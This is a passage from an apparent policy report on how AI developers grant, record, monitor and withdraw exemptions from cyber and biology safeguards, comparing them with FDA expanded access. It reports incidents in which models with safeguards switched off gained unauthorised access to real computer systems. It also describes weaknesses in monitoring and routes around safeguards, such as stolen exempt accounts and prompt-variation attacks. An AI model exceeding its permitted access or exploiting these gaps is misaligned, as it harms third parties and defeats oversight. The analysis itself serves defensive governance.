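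### Barriers in the AI programmes

Independent security researchers get less access than companies, regardless of skill. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, the lowest tier of its cyber programme, and only on a paid plan. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Only some keys qualify, and a passkey stored on a phone does not. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to meet the account-security requirements or lose access.

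Location can rule out an applicant. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says it cannot approve an account for which the programme is unavailable. A hospital's only security specialist may be unable to apply because of where the hospital is, even though criminals can attack it from anywhere.

Some people fit neither the individual nor the organisational route. OpenAI requires individual applicants to turn on Advanced Account Security, which is unavailable for accounts managed by large employers. An analyst whose employer hasn't applied for Daybreak therefore can't apply individually with her work account.

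The developers have good security reasons for many of these requirements. An attacker could obviously get an exception by stealing an approved account, and nobody can copy the passkey on a qualifying physical key to another device. Companies can also supervise their staff, while a person working alone has no colleague to notice misuse. Anthropic's concern about governments seizing access is a reason for caution in some countries. The paid plan is harder to justify on security grounds. A payment record is some evidence of identity, but a government photo ID is better evidence, and the fee falls hardest on volunteers.

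Users approved for an exception may still be unable to get it working. In OpenAI's API, an organisation's owner has to enable Daybreak for a specific project other than the default one, and each request has to name the right access level. OpenAI warns that seeing GPT-6.1 Terra in the model list, or getting an ordinary answer from it, doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. A large company has engineers to sort this out, but a small charity may conclude that the exception is useless.

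Anthropic's users can have a similar problem with their cloud provider. In early October 2026, Anthropic offered the cyber programme on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock only to customers with an exemption from data retention. Bedrock did not yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme normally requires.

The table lists a barrier at each step and a measure that could reduce it.

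| Step | Barrier | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the exception | Blocked users don't know they can apply | Link to the application in the message that reports the block |
| Applying | Cost of a paid plan and a security key | Free keys, and credits for local governments, charities and volunteers |
| Meeting the criteria | No employer, certificates or registered business | Have a person review other evidence |
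| Getting approved | An automated check fails an honest applicant | Let a second reviewer overrule it |
| Using the grant | Wrong account, project or setting | Provide a test request that shows whether the exception is on |

Credits help people who can't afford the plan, and a more flexible identity check helps people who can't pass the current one, but neither remedy removes the other barrier. Anthropic's fund for open-source security, for instance, removes the cost for some volunteers but not the limit on individual access. A developer should find out where people drop out before deciding what to spend money on. The cheapest remedy in the table is probably the link in the block message, which people see when they need an exception.

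### Refusing an applicant fairly

A developer that refuses an applicant should explain why, have someone else review the case, and give an answer by a stated date. OpenAI does little of this for individuals who fail verification. Some can try again, but its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks in detail. Anthropic published general grounds for refusal in its early October rules, but no procedure for appealing to a different reviewer.

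Users can also lose access because of a developer's mistake. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and said the error was its own, but told users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI may have been right to remove access from poorly verified accounts, but it could have promised to review those users first and within a fixed number of days.

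When a developer refuses an application, it can say what it could not confirm without revealing how it detects fraud. A more detailed explanation can teach a dishonest applicant what to forge. "We could not confirm that your company exists; please send an official registry extract" helps an honest firm and tells a criminal little that wasn't already on the application form. If the applicant's work falls outside the programme, the developer should say so, because better documents won't help.

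Someone who didn't make the original decision should review a disputed refusal and have the power to reverse it. For example, two of the patients whom CompAC declined to recommend got approval on appeal. But appeals can also create a gap between groups that use them often and groups that don't. Suppose a developer wrongly refuses 20 companies and 20 individuals, and the second reviewer corrects every mistake that is appealed. If 15 of the companies appeal but only four of the individuals do, five companies and 16 individuals stay wrongly refused. The developer should therefore also review a random sample of unchallenged refusals, drawing more heavily from groups that rarely appeal.

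If an AI developer misses its deadline for deciding on a risky exception, the request should go to a supervisor, and the applicant should receive a new date and the name of the team responsible. The developer should not copy the FDA's rule that treatment may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, since an attacker could then get access by applying when reviewers were busy. In its early October rules, Anthropic aimed to reply to applicants within seven business days, which would also be a reasonable limit for low-risk appeals.

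Some honest applicants can't produce the standard document, so a reviewer should ask what the document was meant to prove and whether something else would prove it. A tester without a registered business could have a client confirm the work by phone, using a number the reviewer finds independently. A researcher without a university post could show published work and explain the project on a video call, much as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework allows for biologists who lack the usual credentials. If doubt remains, the reviewer could approve one project for 30 days and look at the results before allowing more.

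A hospital may be refused access because a government could seize its account, and no substitute document can remove that risk. But the hospital may not need direct access to the model, because an approved security firm could test the hospital's software, report the flaws and provide patches.

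## Recording a grant and limiting what it permits

Suppose a developer lets a hospital use a model to analyse malware, and a year later someone traces a piece of attack code to the hospital's account. The reviewer has changed jobs, and the hospital has a new head of security. Anyone who investigates will depend on what the reviewer wrote down to learn who asked for the exception, what it was for, what evidence the reviewer saw, who decided, which rule that person set aside and why, what conditions applied, and when the exception was due to end.

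Recording who granted an exception is of little use unless the record also shows that they had the authority to grant it. The Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the US Defense Department, relied on waivers of the department's cybersecurity policies without approval from the offices that had issued those policies. Defense One (2024) reported the inspector general's finding that officials "were able to disregard the cybersecurity requirements of seven DOD policies". If the waiver form had included fields for the office that owned each policy and for whether that office had agreed, the missing approvals would have been easy to notice. An AI developer with separate cyber and biology teams needs the same two fields on its form.

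If a committee decides on an exception, the record should include its disagreements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) requires an institutional review board's minutes to show who attended, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and how the board resolved disputed issues. The minutes must also give the basis for refusing research or requiring changes to it, but they need not give the basis for approving it unchanged. A developer should record the basis for approvals too, because a mistaken approval can harm people outside the process.

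Customers see only part of this information. In September 2026 a customer posted the approval notice it had received from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). It lists an organisation ID, a reference number and examples of work that stays blocked, such as ransomware development. Anthropic limited the approval to the uses the customer had described in its application, so the notice alone does not show the scope. The Safeguards Team signed the notice, which gives no reviewer's name, reasons or end date. Anthropic may keep all of these in its own files, but the customer's auditors would not have them. They could at least consult the application, which Anthropic now lets customers download along with the terms they accepted.

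### Form FDA 3926

Form FDA 3926, *Individual Patient Expanded Access Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* (2025), is a short form that American doctors use to request an unapproved drug for one patient and to submit later reports on the case. Most of its numbered fields have a counterpart in an AI exception.

| Field | What the doctor provides | Counterpart for an AI exception |
|---|---|---|
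| 1 and 8 | Contact details, training, licence number, job | The applicant's organisation, role and qualifications |
| 2 | The patient's initials | A staff number for each user |
| 3 and 4 | The date, and whether this is a first request or a follow-up | The same |
| 5 | Diagnosis, earlier treatments and their results, why no other option is left | The task, the blocked requests, the alternatives tried |
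| 6 | Drug, supplier, dose, planned duration, monitoring | Model, safeguard loosened, users, end date, monitoring |
| 7 | The drug company's letter of authorisation | Permission from the owner of the system under test |
| 9 | Safety reports, changes to the treatment plan, closing summary | Incident reports, changes of scope, closing summary |
| 10 | Requests to use the short form and a quicker ethics review | A request for a faster route |
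| 11 | Signed promises to wait for FDA, obtain consent and follow the rules | Signed acceptance of the conditions |

The fifth field is useful because the doctor has to give reasons that someone else can check. In its instructions, FDA (2025) suggests explaining, for example, that the patient has failed on the available therapy or is not eligible for any registered trial. The sixth includes criteria for stopping the treatment, which the doctor writes before the first dose, before there is any bad result to explain away.

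Follow-up reports carry the same application number as the original request, so a reader can trace the whole case. Standard follow-ups include changes to the treatment plan. Anthropic's applicants, by contrast, cannot edit an application after submitting it. This preserves what the reviewer saw, but the developer still needs a separate way to record changes to the work.

Form 3926 is a weak model for recording the decision. FDA's part of the form has space for the date of receipt, the application number, and whether the case is an emergency or involves a rare disease, but not for the reviewer's name or reasons. If the doctor asks for the quicker ethics review, FDA does not send a notice that it has agreed. The form is a good model for the application, but an AI developer that copied it would have to add a place to record the decision.

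### A complete record for a hospital analyst

The record below is invented. A hospital has found three suspicious programs on its radiology computers, and its security analyst wants a model's help to understand them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | CY-2027-0114. First application, received January 6, 2027 |
| Who asked | The hospital's head of information security, on behalf of one analyst (staff number 4471) |
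| Task | Find out what the three programs do, how they hide and which servers they contact |
| Safeguard set aside | The cyber classifier's block on malware analysis. The usage policy and all other safeguards still apply |
| Authority over that safeguard | The cyber safeguards team, which lets trained reviewers loosen it for malware analysis |
| Evidence | Official registry extract; call to the head of security through the hospital's public switchboard on January 7; job description; reference numbers of 14 blocked requests |
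| Alternatives tried | The ordinary model answered 6 of 20 requests. A commercial scanner identified one of the three programs. An outside firm could start in 12 days |
| Risk to others | Low. The analyst will read malicious code and has no need to write any. The main danger is theft of the account |
| Authoriser | Reviewer 27, a trained reviewer for low-risk cyber requests |
| Reviewer's interests | Owns shares in the developer, as all staff do. Has never worked for the hospital or its suppliers. A relative was a patient there in 2024; a supervisor decided on January 8 that the reviewer could continue |
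| Decision and reasons | Approved in part on January 8. The hospital has disconnected 40 computers until it knows which servers to block, and waiting 12 days would delay patients' scans. Refused: permission to write a working exploit, which the task does not require |
| Who and where | Analyst 4471 only, in the project "malware-lab", from the isolated network used for analysis |
| Conditions | Physical security key at sign-in; no work for other organisations; suspected misuse reported to the developer within 24 hours |
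| End date | February 5, 2027. Access ends automatically |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Someone else uses the account; the analyst changes jobs; any of the evidence proves false; anyone uses the access to write malware. The duty officer can withdraw it alone |
| Renewal | New request by January 29, with results so far and the reason the work is unfinished |
| Closing report | Within 10 working days of the end: findings, requests still blocked, any incidents |

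An investigator could check most of these entries a year later. The developer's logs would show whether it blocked 14 requests, and the hospital would know whether 40 computers were offline that week. But a reason such as "trusted customer with a legitimate need" would fit almost every application the developer approves, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

The refused part of the request matters as much as the approved part, because if the reviewer hadn't recorded that the exploit was refused, the analyst or an investigator might have thought the approval covered it. The entry about the reviewer's relative is there because someone other than the reviewer judged whether the connection mattered.

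This record can be quick to write despite its length. The applicant supplies the first few entries and the alternatives, and the developer can use standard wording for most of the conditions. The reviewer mainly has to describe the risk and the interests and give the reasons, which is realistic in the half-hour suggested earlier for a low-risk request.

### From the record to the settings

If the hospital used OpenAI's models, its exception would fall under Daybreak Blue, the tier that covers malware analysis. After approval, access is still off by default, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains how an organisation turns it on for particular people and projects.

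For staff who sign in through ChatGPT, the owner of the hospital's workspace keeps Daybreak off in the general settings and turns it on for a role that only the analyst holds. The change takes about ten minutes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the analyst must also turn on a switch before sending a request. For software that calls the model through the API, the organisation's owner enables Daybreak for one project. Only that project's access keys can use Daybreak, and the project's manager cannot change the setting.

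With the switch off by default, an approved analyst does routine work under the same safeguards as everyone else. This prevents accidents better than it prevents theft, because an intruder who takes over the analyst's session can turn the switch on.

Sign-in and network rules are the main technical protection against theft. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red, so staff log in through their employer's system, and an employee who leaves loses access when the employer closes the work account. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for its GPT-6 Cyber model only from network addresses the customer has listed. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* permits up to 50 addresses or ranges. A project's list replaces the organisation's list, so a careless administrator could exempt a project from a strict company-wide list by giving it a looser one.

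A stolen key doesn't work from an address outside the approved list. But the hospital in the example already has malicious software on its computers, and if the list covered the whole hospital, a request from one of those computers would come from an approved address. The record therefore restricts the analyst to an isolated network.

Moving a project can also leave an exception where nobody intended one. If the approved setup points to the wrong project, OpenAI tells customers to stop testing, correct the setup, and confirm whether to remove the old access. OpenAI also asks teams to choose a narrow first task and name who will run it and who will review it.

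Anthropic attaches exceptions to workspaces, which are separate areas of a customer's account with their own users. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the company issues a grant to the organisation, and an administrator then adds it to a workspace and activates it. Only administrators can see or manage grants. Cyber grants cannot go into the default workspace, where an administrator could easily expose them to people who don't need them. A workspace stays inactive until it meets the programme's security requirements.

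In the two higher tiers, Anthropic counts every administrator towards the user limit. If a firm with 75 people on Red Team Access hired one more administrator, all its workspaces would lose the exception until it removed someone. This gives firms a strong reason to keep their user lists short, although a firm could discover the rule during an urgent job.

Both companies exclude their customers' customers by default. For each service a security firm offers to clients, Anthropic has the firm confirm six security commitments and name the officer who signs off. The signature prevents the firm from later blaming an unauthorised employee, though it does not prove that the officer understood the service. OpenAI has a similar route for partners, whose trained staff operate the model while clients receive the results.

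Settings can limit an exception by user, project, network and kind of safeguard, but they can't limit its purpose nearly as precisely. In its September notice, Anthropic approved only the uses the customer had described, but it stopped blocking dual-use cyber work in general for the whole organisation. In the hospital's case, a classifier that allows the analysis of three malicious programs will presumably allow the analysis of a fourth. The written scope therefore has to specify which uses are approved, and the developer can enforce that limit only by comparing the record with what the analyst does.

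### Matching knowledge to credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a system that would follow the subject of each answer more closely. It would work in four steps:

1. The developer and outside experts divide a field into small pieces of knowledge and sort them by risk. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and using special equipment. The experts would rate each piece by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes.
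2. The developer chooses a credential for each category. In Wybitul's example, anyone can ask about basic biology, a user needs an identity check for gene-editing protocols, and a question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system works out which category it belongs to.
4. The system looks up the user's credentials. It then answers or refuses, and a refusal tells the user which credential is missing. If the category is uncertain, it can let the model answer but keep more detailed logs and review the answer before the user sees it.

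Some attackers split a forbidden question into several that look harmless. Under this system, they would need a credential for each sensitive part, so clever wording would help them less.

Wybitul considers three ways to build the third step. The first, separate models for different users, would be the most secure because unauthorised users' models would lack the restricted knowledge, but a developer might have to maintain dozens of models. The second is a single model that keeps each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module, with an outside program that stops the answer if an unauthorised user triggers that module. Wybitul had not tested this design. The third is classifiers of the kind Anthropic already uses, but these are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit this weakness.

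Identity checks would cost less than $2 per user. Certificates would cost more to verify, but Wybitul gives no price for them. To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens, and found that it would affect 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a search for words such as "virus" and "genom" in the topic labels of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans, so it leaves out companies that use the API. Most users would therefore hardly notice the system, but people whose whole job involves pathogens would be blocked all day unless they had a certificate, which they would need to verify only once.

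Wybitul acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that honest researchers need, that classifiers will miscategorize some answers, and that linking real identities to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Certificates also differ between countries, so Wybitul suggests that staff approve some researchers by hand until a better method exists, which amounts to granting individual exceptions.

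Another objection follows from Wybitul's premise that whether a dual-use request is harmful depends on who makes it and why. A biosafety certificate helps establish who is asking but gives little evidence of why. It cannot show that the work is finished, or that the ordinary model would have been enough. Credentials therefore suit moderate risks shared by a large profession, where writing thousands of separate records would achieve little. For exploit writing or the most dangerous biology, the developer still needs to tie the grant to a particular project and an end date. Anthropic's three cyber tiers are a rough version of the same idea, with a few broad categories instead of many small ones.

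### End dates, renewals and grants nobody needs

Anthropic's September notice has no end date. Organisations following OpenAI's onboarding guide confirm their approved users, workspace, models and products, but not a date on which the approval lapses. OpenAI does remove individual users who no longer have a qualifying security key, but an analyst who still has one can keep the exception months after finishing the job.

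Grants without end dates accumulate quickly. Suppose a developer approves 100 a month and each job takes three months. After two years it has 2,400 active grants, of which only about 300 are still needed. An attacker could steal any of the other 2,100, and its owner might not notice because they no longer use it.

Shorter grants reduce this risk but take more work. If a job lasts about a year and each renewal takes a reviewer 30 minutes, three-month grants need three renewals, or an hour and a half, and monthly grants need 11, or five and a half hours. If jobs end at random points, the exception stays open after the work is done for an average of six weeks with three-month grants and about two weeks with monthly ones. Monthly renewal is hard to justify for malware analysis, but it may be worth the time for attacks on power grid controls.

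Some people need an exception for as long as they hold their job. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the FDA can require monitoring when it authorises long-term treatment. A developer could similarly give a full-time malware analyst a year's access in return for closer checks.

An end date is useless if access continues after it. Federal News Network reported that the US Department of Homeland Security was running 136 programmes with expired security authorisations, some of them classified as secret or top secret. A department may hesitate to shut down a system that people rely on. An AI developer has an easier choice, because a user whose exception expires can still use the ordinary model. The developer can warn the user a week before the exception expires, end it automatically, and let a duty officer extend it by a few days in an emergency.

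Renewal can turn into a formality. In April 2015 the chief information officer of the US Office of Personnel Management extended security authorisations that had expired or would expire through fiscal 2016, planning to streamline the process after a large modernisation project. FedScoop's *Audit* reports that, according to the inspector general, the decision effectively stopped authorisation work at the agency. GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that when assessors later tried to catch up in a "sprint", they lacked enough accurate and complete information to judge the risks. An AI developer that extended all its grants at once would save time that year, but its customers would have less reason to update their evidence.

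Renewal is also the best time to correct a scope that was too wide. Applicants tend to ask for everything they might need, and a busy reviewer may approve it all to avoid a second application. After three months, the developer can see what the customer used. If the developer approved five kinds of work and the customer did two, it should renew those two and ask for a reason before renewing the others.

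TIGTA, the watchdog for the US tax authority, advised the agency to periodically review its list of computers exempt from security scans and to start scanning any that lacked the required documents. An AI developer can treat exceptions without a proper record the same way, restoring the default policy unless someone can justify the exception. The developer should give the customer a short warning first, since the missing document may be the developer's fault.

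### Detailed records and applicants' privacy

A good record contains information that could do harm if it leaked. Anyone who reads the hospital's file learns that the radiology computers are infected, which scanner missed the malware, and which employee can use a model with looser safeguards. Applicants also hand over personal documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that people who want Daybreak must be willing to share "extended personally identifying information".

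Collecting less information protects privacy only up to a point. The FDA describes Form 3926 as collecting "the minimum information necessary", but that includes the patient's diagnosis and treatment history, which reviewers need to judge the request. The form protects the patient's identity by using initials instead of a name. The hospital's record similarly uses a staff number, and the developer can keep the matching name in a separate file that few employees can open.

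Deciding what to keep from an identity document is harder. The applicant is safest if the developer deletes the passport scan after checking it and records only "verified". But if the check turns out to be faulty, the developer can't tell which approvals depended on it. After the verification fault described earlier, OpenAI told unaffected users that they did not need to verify again, so it evidently could tell which accounts were affected. A developer can do this without keeping the scan if it records the type of document, the date, and the method and version of the check. It could not then re-examine a suspected forgery, which is acceptable for malware analysis but perhaps not for attacks on critical infrastructure.

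The developer should therefore record the decision in detail but keep little information about the person. An investigator most needs to know which alternatives were tried and why the reviewer approved the exception, and recording this doesn't require a home address or a photograph. For a low-risk exception, the developer could delete the identity file a fixed time after the grant ends and keep the rest, with names removed, to compare with later cases. Before people apply, the developer should tell them how long it will keep their identity file, because an independent researcher may reasonably decide that a month of looser safeguards is not worth leaving a passport on file for years.

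## Monitoring use and withdrawing a grant

The record of a grant describes what the reviewer believed at approval. The applicant may have lied, or later a thief may take over the account or an honest user may drift into work that nobody approved. A developer can discover these problems only by monitoring what approved users do, and it needs a way to withdraw the exception.

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic described seven ways someone might get sustained help from Claude with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One was to exploit a trusted user's exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic considered this less likely than the use of a publicly known jailbreak, and relied on four countermeasures:

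- Staff vet each applicant by hand, checking its legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security.
- Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use the model.
- Outside firms look for leaked access keys, especially markets selling keys from exempt organisations.
- Exempt customers have to meet security requirements.

Anthropic assumed that building such a weapon would take dozens of questions over weeks or months, which gives monitoring time to work. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker where a small amount of help would be enough. Many cyber exceptions are like this, because an approved tester can get a working exploit in one session. Monitoring may then be too late to stop the first attack, but it can still prevent later ones.

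Anthropic's later reports describe the same basic defences. The contents of its February 2026 risk report list access controls and offline monitoring among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. The August 2026 risk report disclosed a large gap in these protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors work with its models, from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each.

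These figures count the people who could have misused the models, whether or not they did. But the public 2025 report had said that Anthropic gave exemptions to manually vetted users with a business need, so its readers would not have expected tens of thousands of contractors to be working without the classifiers. A developer should compile its list of exceptions from the accounts where a safeguard is off, because a list of approved applications will miss cases like this one.

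An exception can also go wrong when everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests. Developers therefore have to monitor what the model does on an approved user's behalf, as well as what the user asks for.

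### From an automated flag to withdrawal

The hospital analyst in the earlier example had permission to study three malicious programs but not to write an exploit. Monitoring begins with software that looks for signs that the account is being used outside that permission, such as a request for an exploit or a sign-in from an unexpected network. Anthropic notes that classifiers that review conversations afterwards can be more accurate than those that block requests, because they don't have to produce a result within moments.

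Reviewing use afterwards is too slow for a model that acts on its own. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its internal tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to give their monitoring software the written scope of each exercise and to end any run that goes beyond it. A developer could do the same with ordinary grants by giving the monitor the scope from the grant record. At the hospital, the monitor would then treat malware analysis as expected and exploit writing as outside the grant.

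A reviewer then reads the flagged activity alongside the record. Many flags will be false alarms, because approved users' jobs involve alarming material. Suppose 1,000 accounts have exceptions, five of them are being misused, and the monitor flags four of those five and 5% of the rest. The reviewer gets about 54 flags, and about 50 are false. With so many false alarms, a developer has good reason not to withdraw access automatically after every flag, but reviewers also learn to expect nothing serious. Anthropic had this problem when checking its training environments, where staff sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. A developer should at least require a written reason for closing a flag on an exempt account.

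If the reviewer still has doubts, they should next call the customer's contact, the hospital's head of security, on the number already on file. A specific question, such as whether the analyst was working on Tuesday night, is more useful than asking whether all the activity was legitimate. The reviewer should skip the call if the contact is also a suspect or if waiting for an answer would be dangerous.

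The developer can then narrow the grant by removing one user, project or kind of work, or suspend the whole exception during an investigation. During a suspension, the customer can normally keep using the ordinary model. The developer can also intervene in a single request without ending the approval. OpenAI, for example, may block or slow an approved user's request, or send it to another model.

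Withdrawing a grant is appropriate when the investigation confirms that the applicant lied, the user deliberately broke the terms, or the organisation can't secure its accounts. The one explicit ground Anthropic gives for removal from its cyber programme is serving customers without approval. Banning someone from the whole service is a separate, harsher step. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total does not measure how often vetted users abuse their exceptions.

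The developer also needs to report serious incidents outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. If an attack may be under way, the developer should warn the likely victim first. It should also tell other developers, because a user who loses access at one company can apply to another. The developer should share technical signs of the attack early, but wait for firm evidence before naming a customer as an attacker, because the account may have been stolen from an innocent person.

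### Stored data and confidentiality

Some misuse is visible only when someone compares many requests. In an example from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them might look like an odd question, but together they are obviously an attack. A system that deletes each request after answering it cannot compare them.

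Many customers have good reasons not to want their requests stored. Lawyers handle privileged documents, and banks hold information that could move markets. These customers often use zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their requests or the system's answers.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement by default for its most capable models. It now stores their inputs and outputs for 30 days, or longer if its systems flag them or the law requires it. Staff can't read the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for instance after a flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

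Thirty days of storage is short compared with the duration of the misuse Anthropic had in mind in 2025. If someone asked 48 questions evenly over 12 weeks, only about 17 would be in storage at any time. The monitor would have to detect the pattern from those 17, or flag an early question so that Anthropic kept it.

Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme, even for Opus and Sonnet models, which the June rule does not cover. The exception is organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, which can use the programme for internal work with nothing stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this exemption as a temporary arrangement for eligible customers that the company can withdraw, including for misuse. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply.

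An organisation with both exemptions has looser cyber classifiers and no history that anyone can search. This is hard to reconcile with the equivalence test discussed earlier, because monitoring was one of the controls meant to compensate for a looser classifier. Banks and hospitals may be safer customers than most, but anyone who steals one of their accounts benefits from the same lack of records.

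Anthropic's restriction on Amazon Bedrock, described earlier, admits only customers exempt from data retention, because other Bedrock customers can't meet the programme's requirement for human review of safety flags. Exempt customers don't have to meet it. The rule reflects what the platform can do, so it isn't evidence that customers who store nothing are safer.

OpenAI's approval of a customer for Daybreak does not change the customer's retention settings, so a customer with zero data retention can keep it. To use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention, however, the customer must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

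Anthropic hopes to resolve the conflict between zero data retention and monitoring for misuse with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced on September 1, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that it could match the protection of zero data retention while policing malicious use. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

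Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a customer can keep its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff, who already have clearance to read the material. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the cloud provider bills for storage. The company planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, but in early December its cyber programme still described it as forthcoming.

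Sending flags to the customer should work well against a thief, because a hospital that learns of a stolen account has good reason to close it. It is much weaker against a customer that deceived the developer, since the flag would go to the people under suspicion. For exempt accounts, the developer could also receive a short notice with the type and severity of each flag but none of the content. It could then suspend the exception if the flag was severe or the customer missed a deadline to respond. The customer's documents would stay private, and the developer would still know about any flag a dishonest customer ignored.

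### What happens to reports of harm in medicine

Compassionate use relies on doctors to report harm. An unexpected reaction in one patient may be the first sign of a danger to everyone taking the drug, including its trial volunteers. FDA can respond with a clinical hold. GAO explains that during a hold, the company may not give the drug to any volunteer or recruit new ones. A hold can be very costly for a small company with a single drug, which helps explain why some companies fear adverse events outside their trials.

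FDA's decisions give companies little reason for this fear. From 2010 through 2016, the agency's drug centre made 321 regulatory decisions on new drugs, and 28% of those drugs had earlier been available through expanded access. FDA approved 84% of the drugs with expanded access and 76% of the others. It based none of its refusals on adverse events from expanded access. In one case, such events alone led to a potentially unfavourable label change concerning an interaction with another drug. FDA did not attribute the vast majority of the deaths and serious events to the experimental drugs.

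The higher approval rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that expanded access programmes often ruin a drug's chances. It does not mean that they help a drug get approved, since companies tend to open them late, when a drug already looks promising. FDA's *Expanded Access* still reports no known case in which such an event prevented approval. FDA also lifted the two clinical holds mentioned earlier, and development continued, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation.

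In 2017 GAO checked nine documents that FDA used to communicate with companies and found that only one mentioned how the agency might use these data, and only vaguely. FDA revised its guidance that October to list the factors its reviewers consider. Citeline's *Expanded Access Program Improving, But Sponsor Concerns Linger* reports that many of the people GAO later interviewed found the new guidance helpful, but some companies still worried that FDA would use the data against them.

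An AI customer has a similar reason not to report accidents. If a security firm's model accidentally accesses a third party's server, the firm may fear losing its exception if it reports the incident. The developer should therefore state in advance that it will not permanently withdraw a grant merely because a customer promptly reports an accident. It should still suspend access until the customer fixes the cause.

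A developer that grants an exception should not promise to ignore reports of harm. State right-to-try laws usually told FDA to disregard adverse events among patients treated under them, and Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA struggles to react to ‘right to try’ laws* reports researchers' objection that it is absurd for scientists not to look at pertinent evidence. The evidence may be better in AI than in medicine, because a stored session shows what the user asked and what the model did, whereas it can be unclear whether a very ill patient died of the disease or the drug. However, a patient's doctor usually sees the harm, while the victim of a cyberattack may not know that an AI model was involved. Developers therefore can't rely on reports alone, especially from users who intended the harm.

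### Suspending and withdrawing a grant fairly

A developer should suspend an exception immediately if waiting could let someone cause serious harm, and explain afterwards. In other cases, the developer should first give the customer notice, reasons and a chance to reply. The table shows how a developer could apply this to a cyber grant.

| Finding | First action | Notice and reasons | Work in progress |
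|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a stolen account | Suspend the account at once | Call the contact on file; written reasons within one working day | A colleague continues after a fresh identity check |
| The model acts outside its permitted scope | Stop the run and suspend autonomous use | Same day, with the relevant logs | Staff continue by hand until they fix the cause |
| Work outside the written scope, with no sign of danger | Ask for an explanation | Five working days to reply before narrowing the grant | Approved work continues |
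| A minor security requirement has lapsed | Send a warning | Seven days to correct it | Work continues until the deadline |
| Strong evidence that the application was false | Suspend; withdraw if confirmed | Reasons, and a chance to reply before withdrawal | The owner of the tested system receives the results |

OpenAI explains why individuals lost access more clearly than how they can regain it. When someone loses Daybreak because their plan or security settings no longer qualify, the notice indicates which requirement changed, and they keep their ChatGPT account and existing chats. Correcting the problem does not restore access automatically. Someone who lost access by switching off a security setting must verify their identity again, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. That is reasonable after a suspected theft, but harsh on a tester who changed a setting by mistake and corrected it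 within an hour.

Anthropic promises less. In early October 2026 it said only that it might "review, narrow, or withdraw" a grant. It later added that it may do so "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Customers now have a stated ground, but in the programme's guidance Anthropic sets no notice period and does not promise reasons. It needs to be able to act quickly against an attacker, but it could do so and still promise an explanation within a fixed time.

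The developer can give specific reasons for withdrawing a grant without helping an attacker avoid detection. A notice such as "Your account requested exploits for a system outside your approved scope on March 3" gives an honest firm something to answer without revealing which classifier flagged the request. Someone who did not make the decision should hear the firm's reply, as with appeals against refusal.

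Customers who lose an exception also need a way to finish or hand over their work. They can still use the ordinary model, so the loss is less drastic than losing a model altogether, as users of Fable 5 did for a time in June 2026, but it can leave a job half done. For example, a penetration tester may have left test accounts or software on a client's computers, and if nobody removes them, a criminal could use them later.

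The developer should therefore let a suspended customer read and download its earlier results, unless the customer is a suspect. If it is, the developer can send the owner of the tested system any list of the tester's changes that its logs contain. An approved security firm can finish urgent work. The tester's contract should also require the tester to keep a running list of every change outside the AI system, so that the client can clean up even if the developer stored nothing.

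If the investigation clears the customer, the developer should restore the exception without requiring a new application and extend the end date by the days lost. It should also record why the suspension was wrong, so that the next reviewer does not treat the old flag as evidence of guilt.

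## Auditing the exceptions

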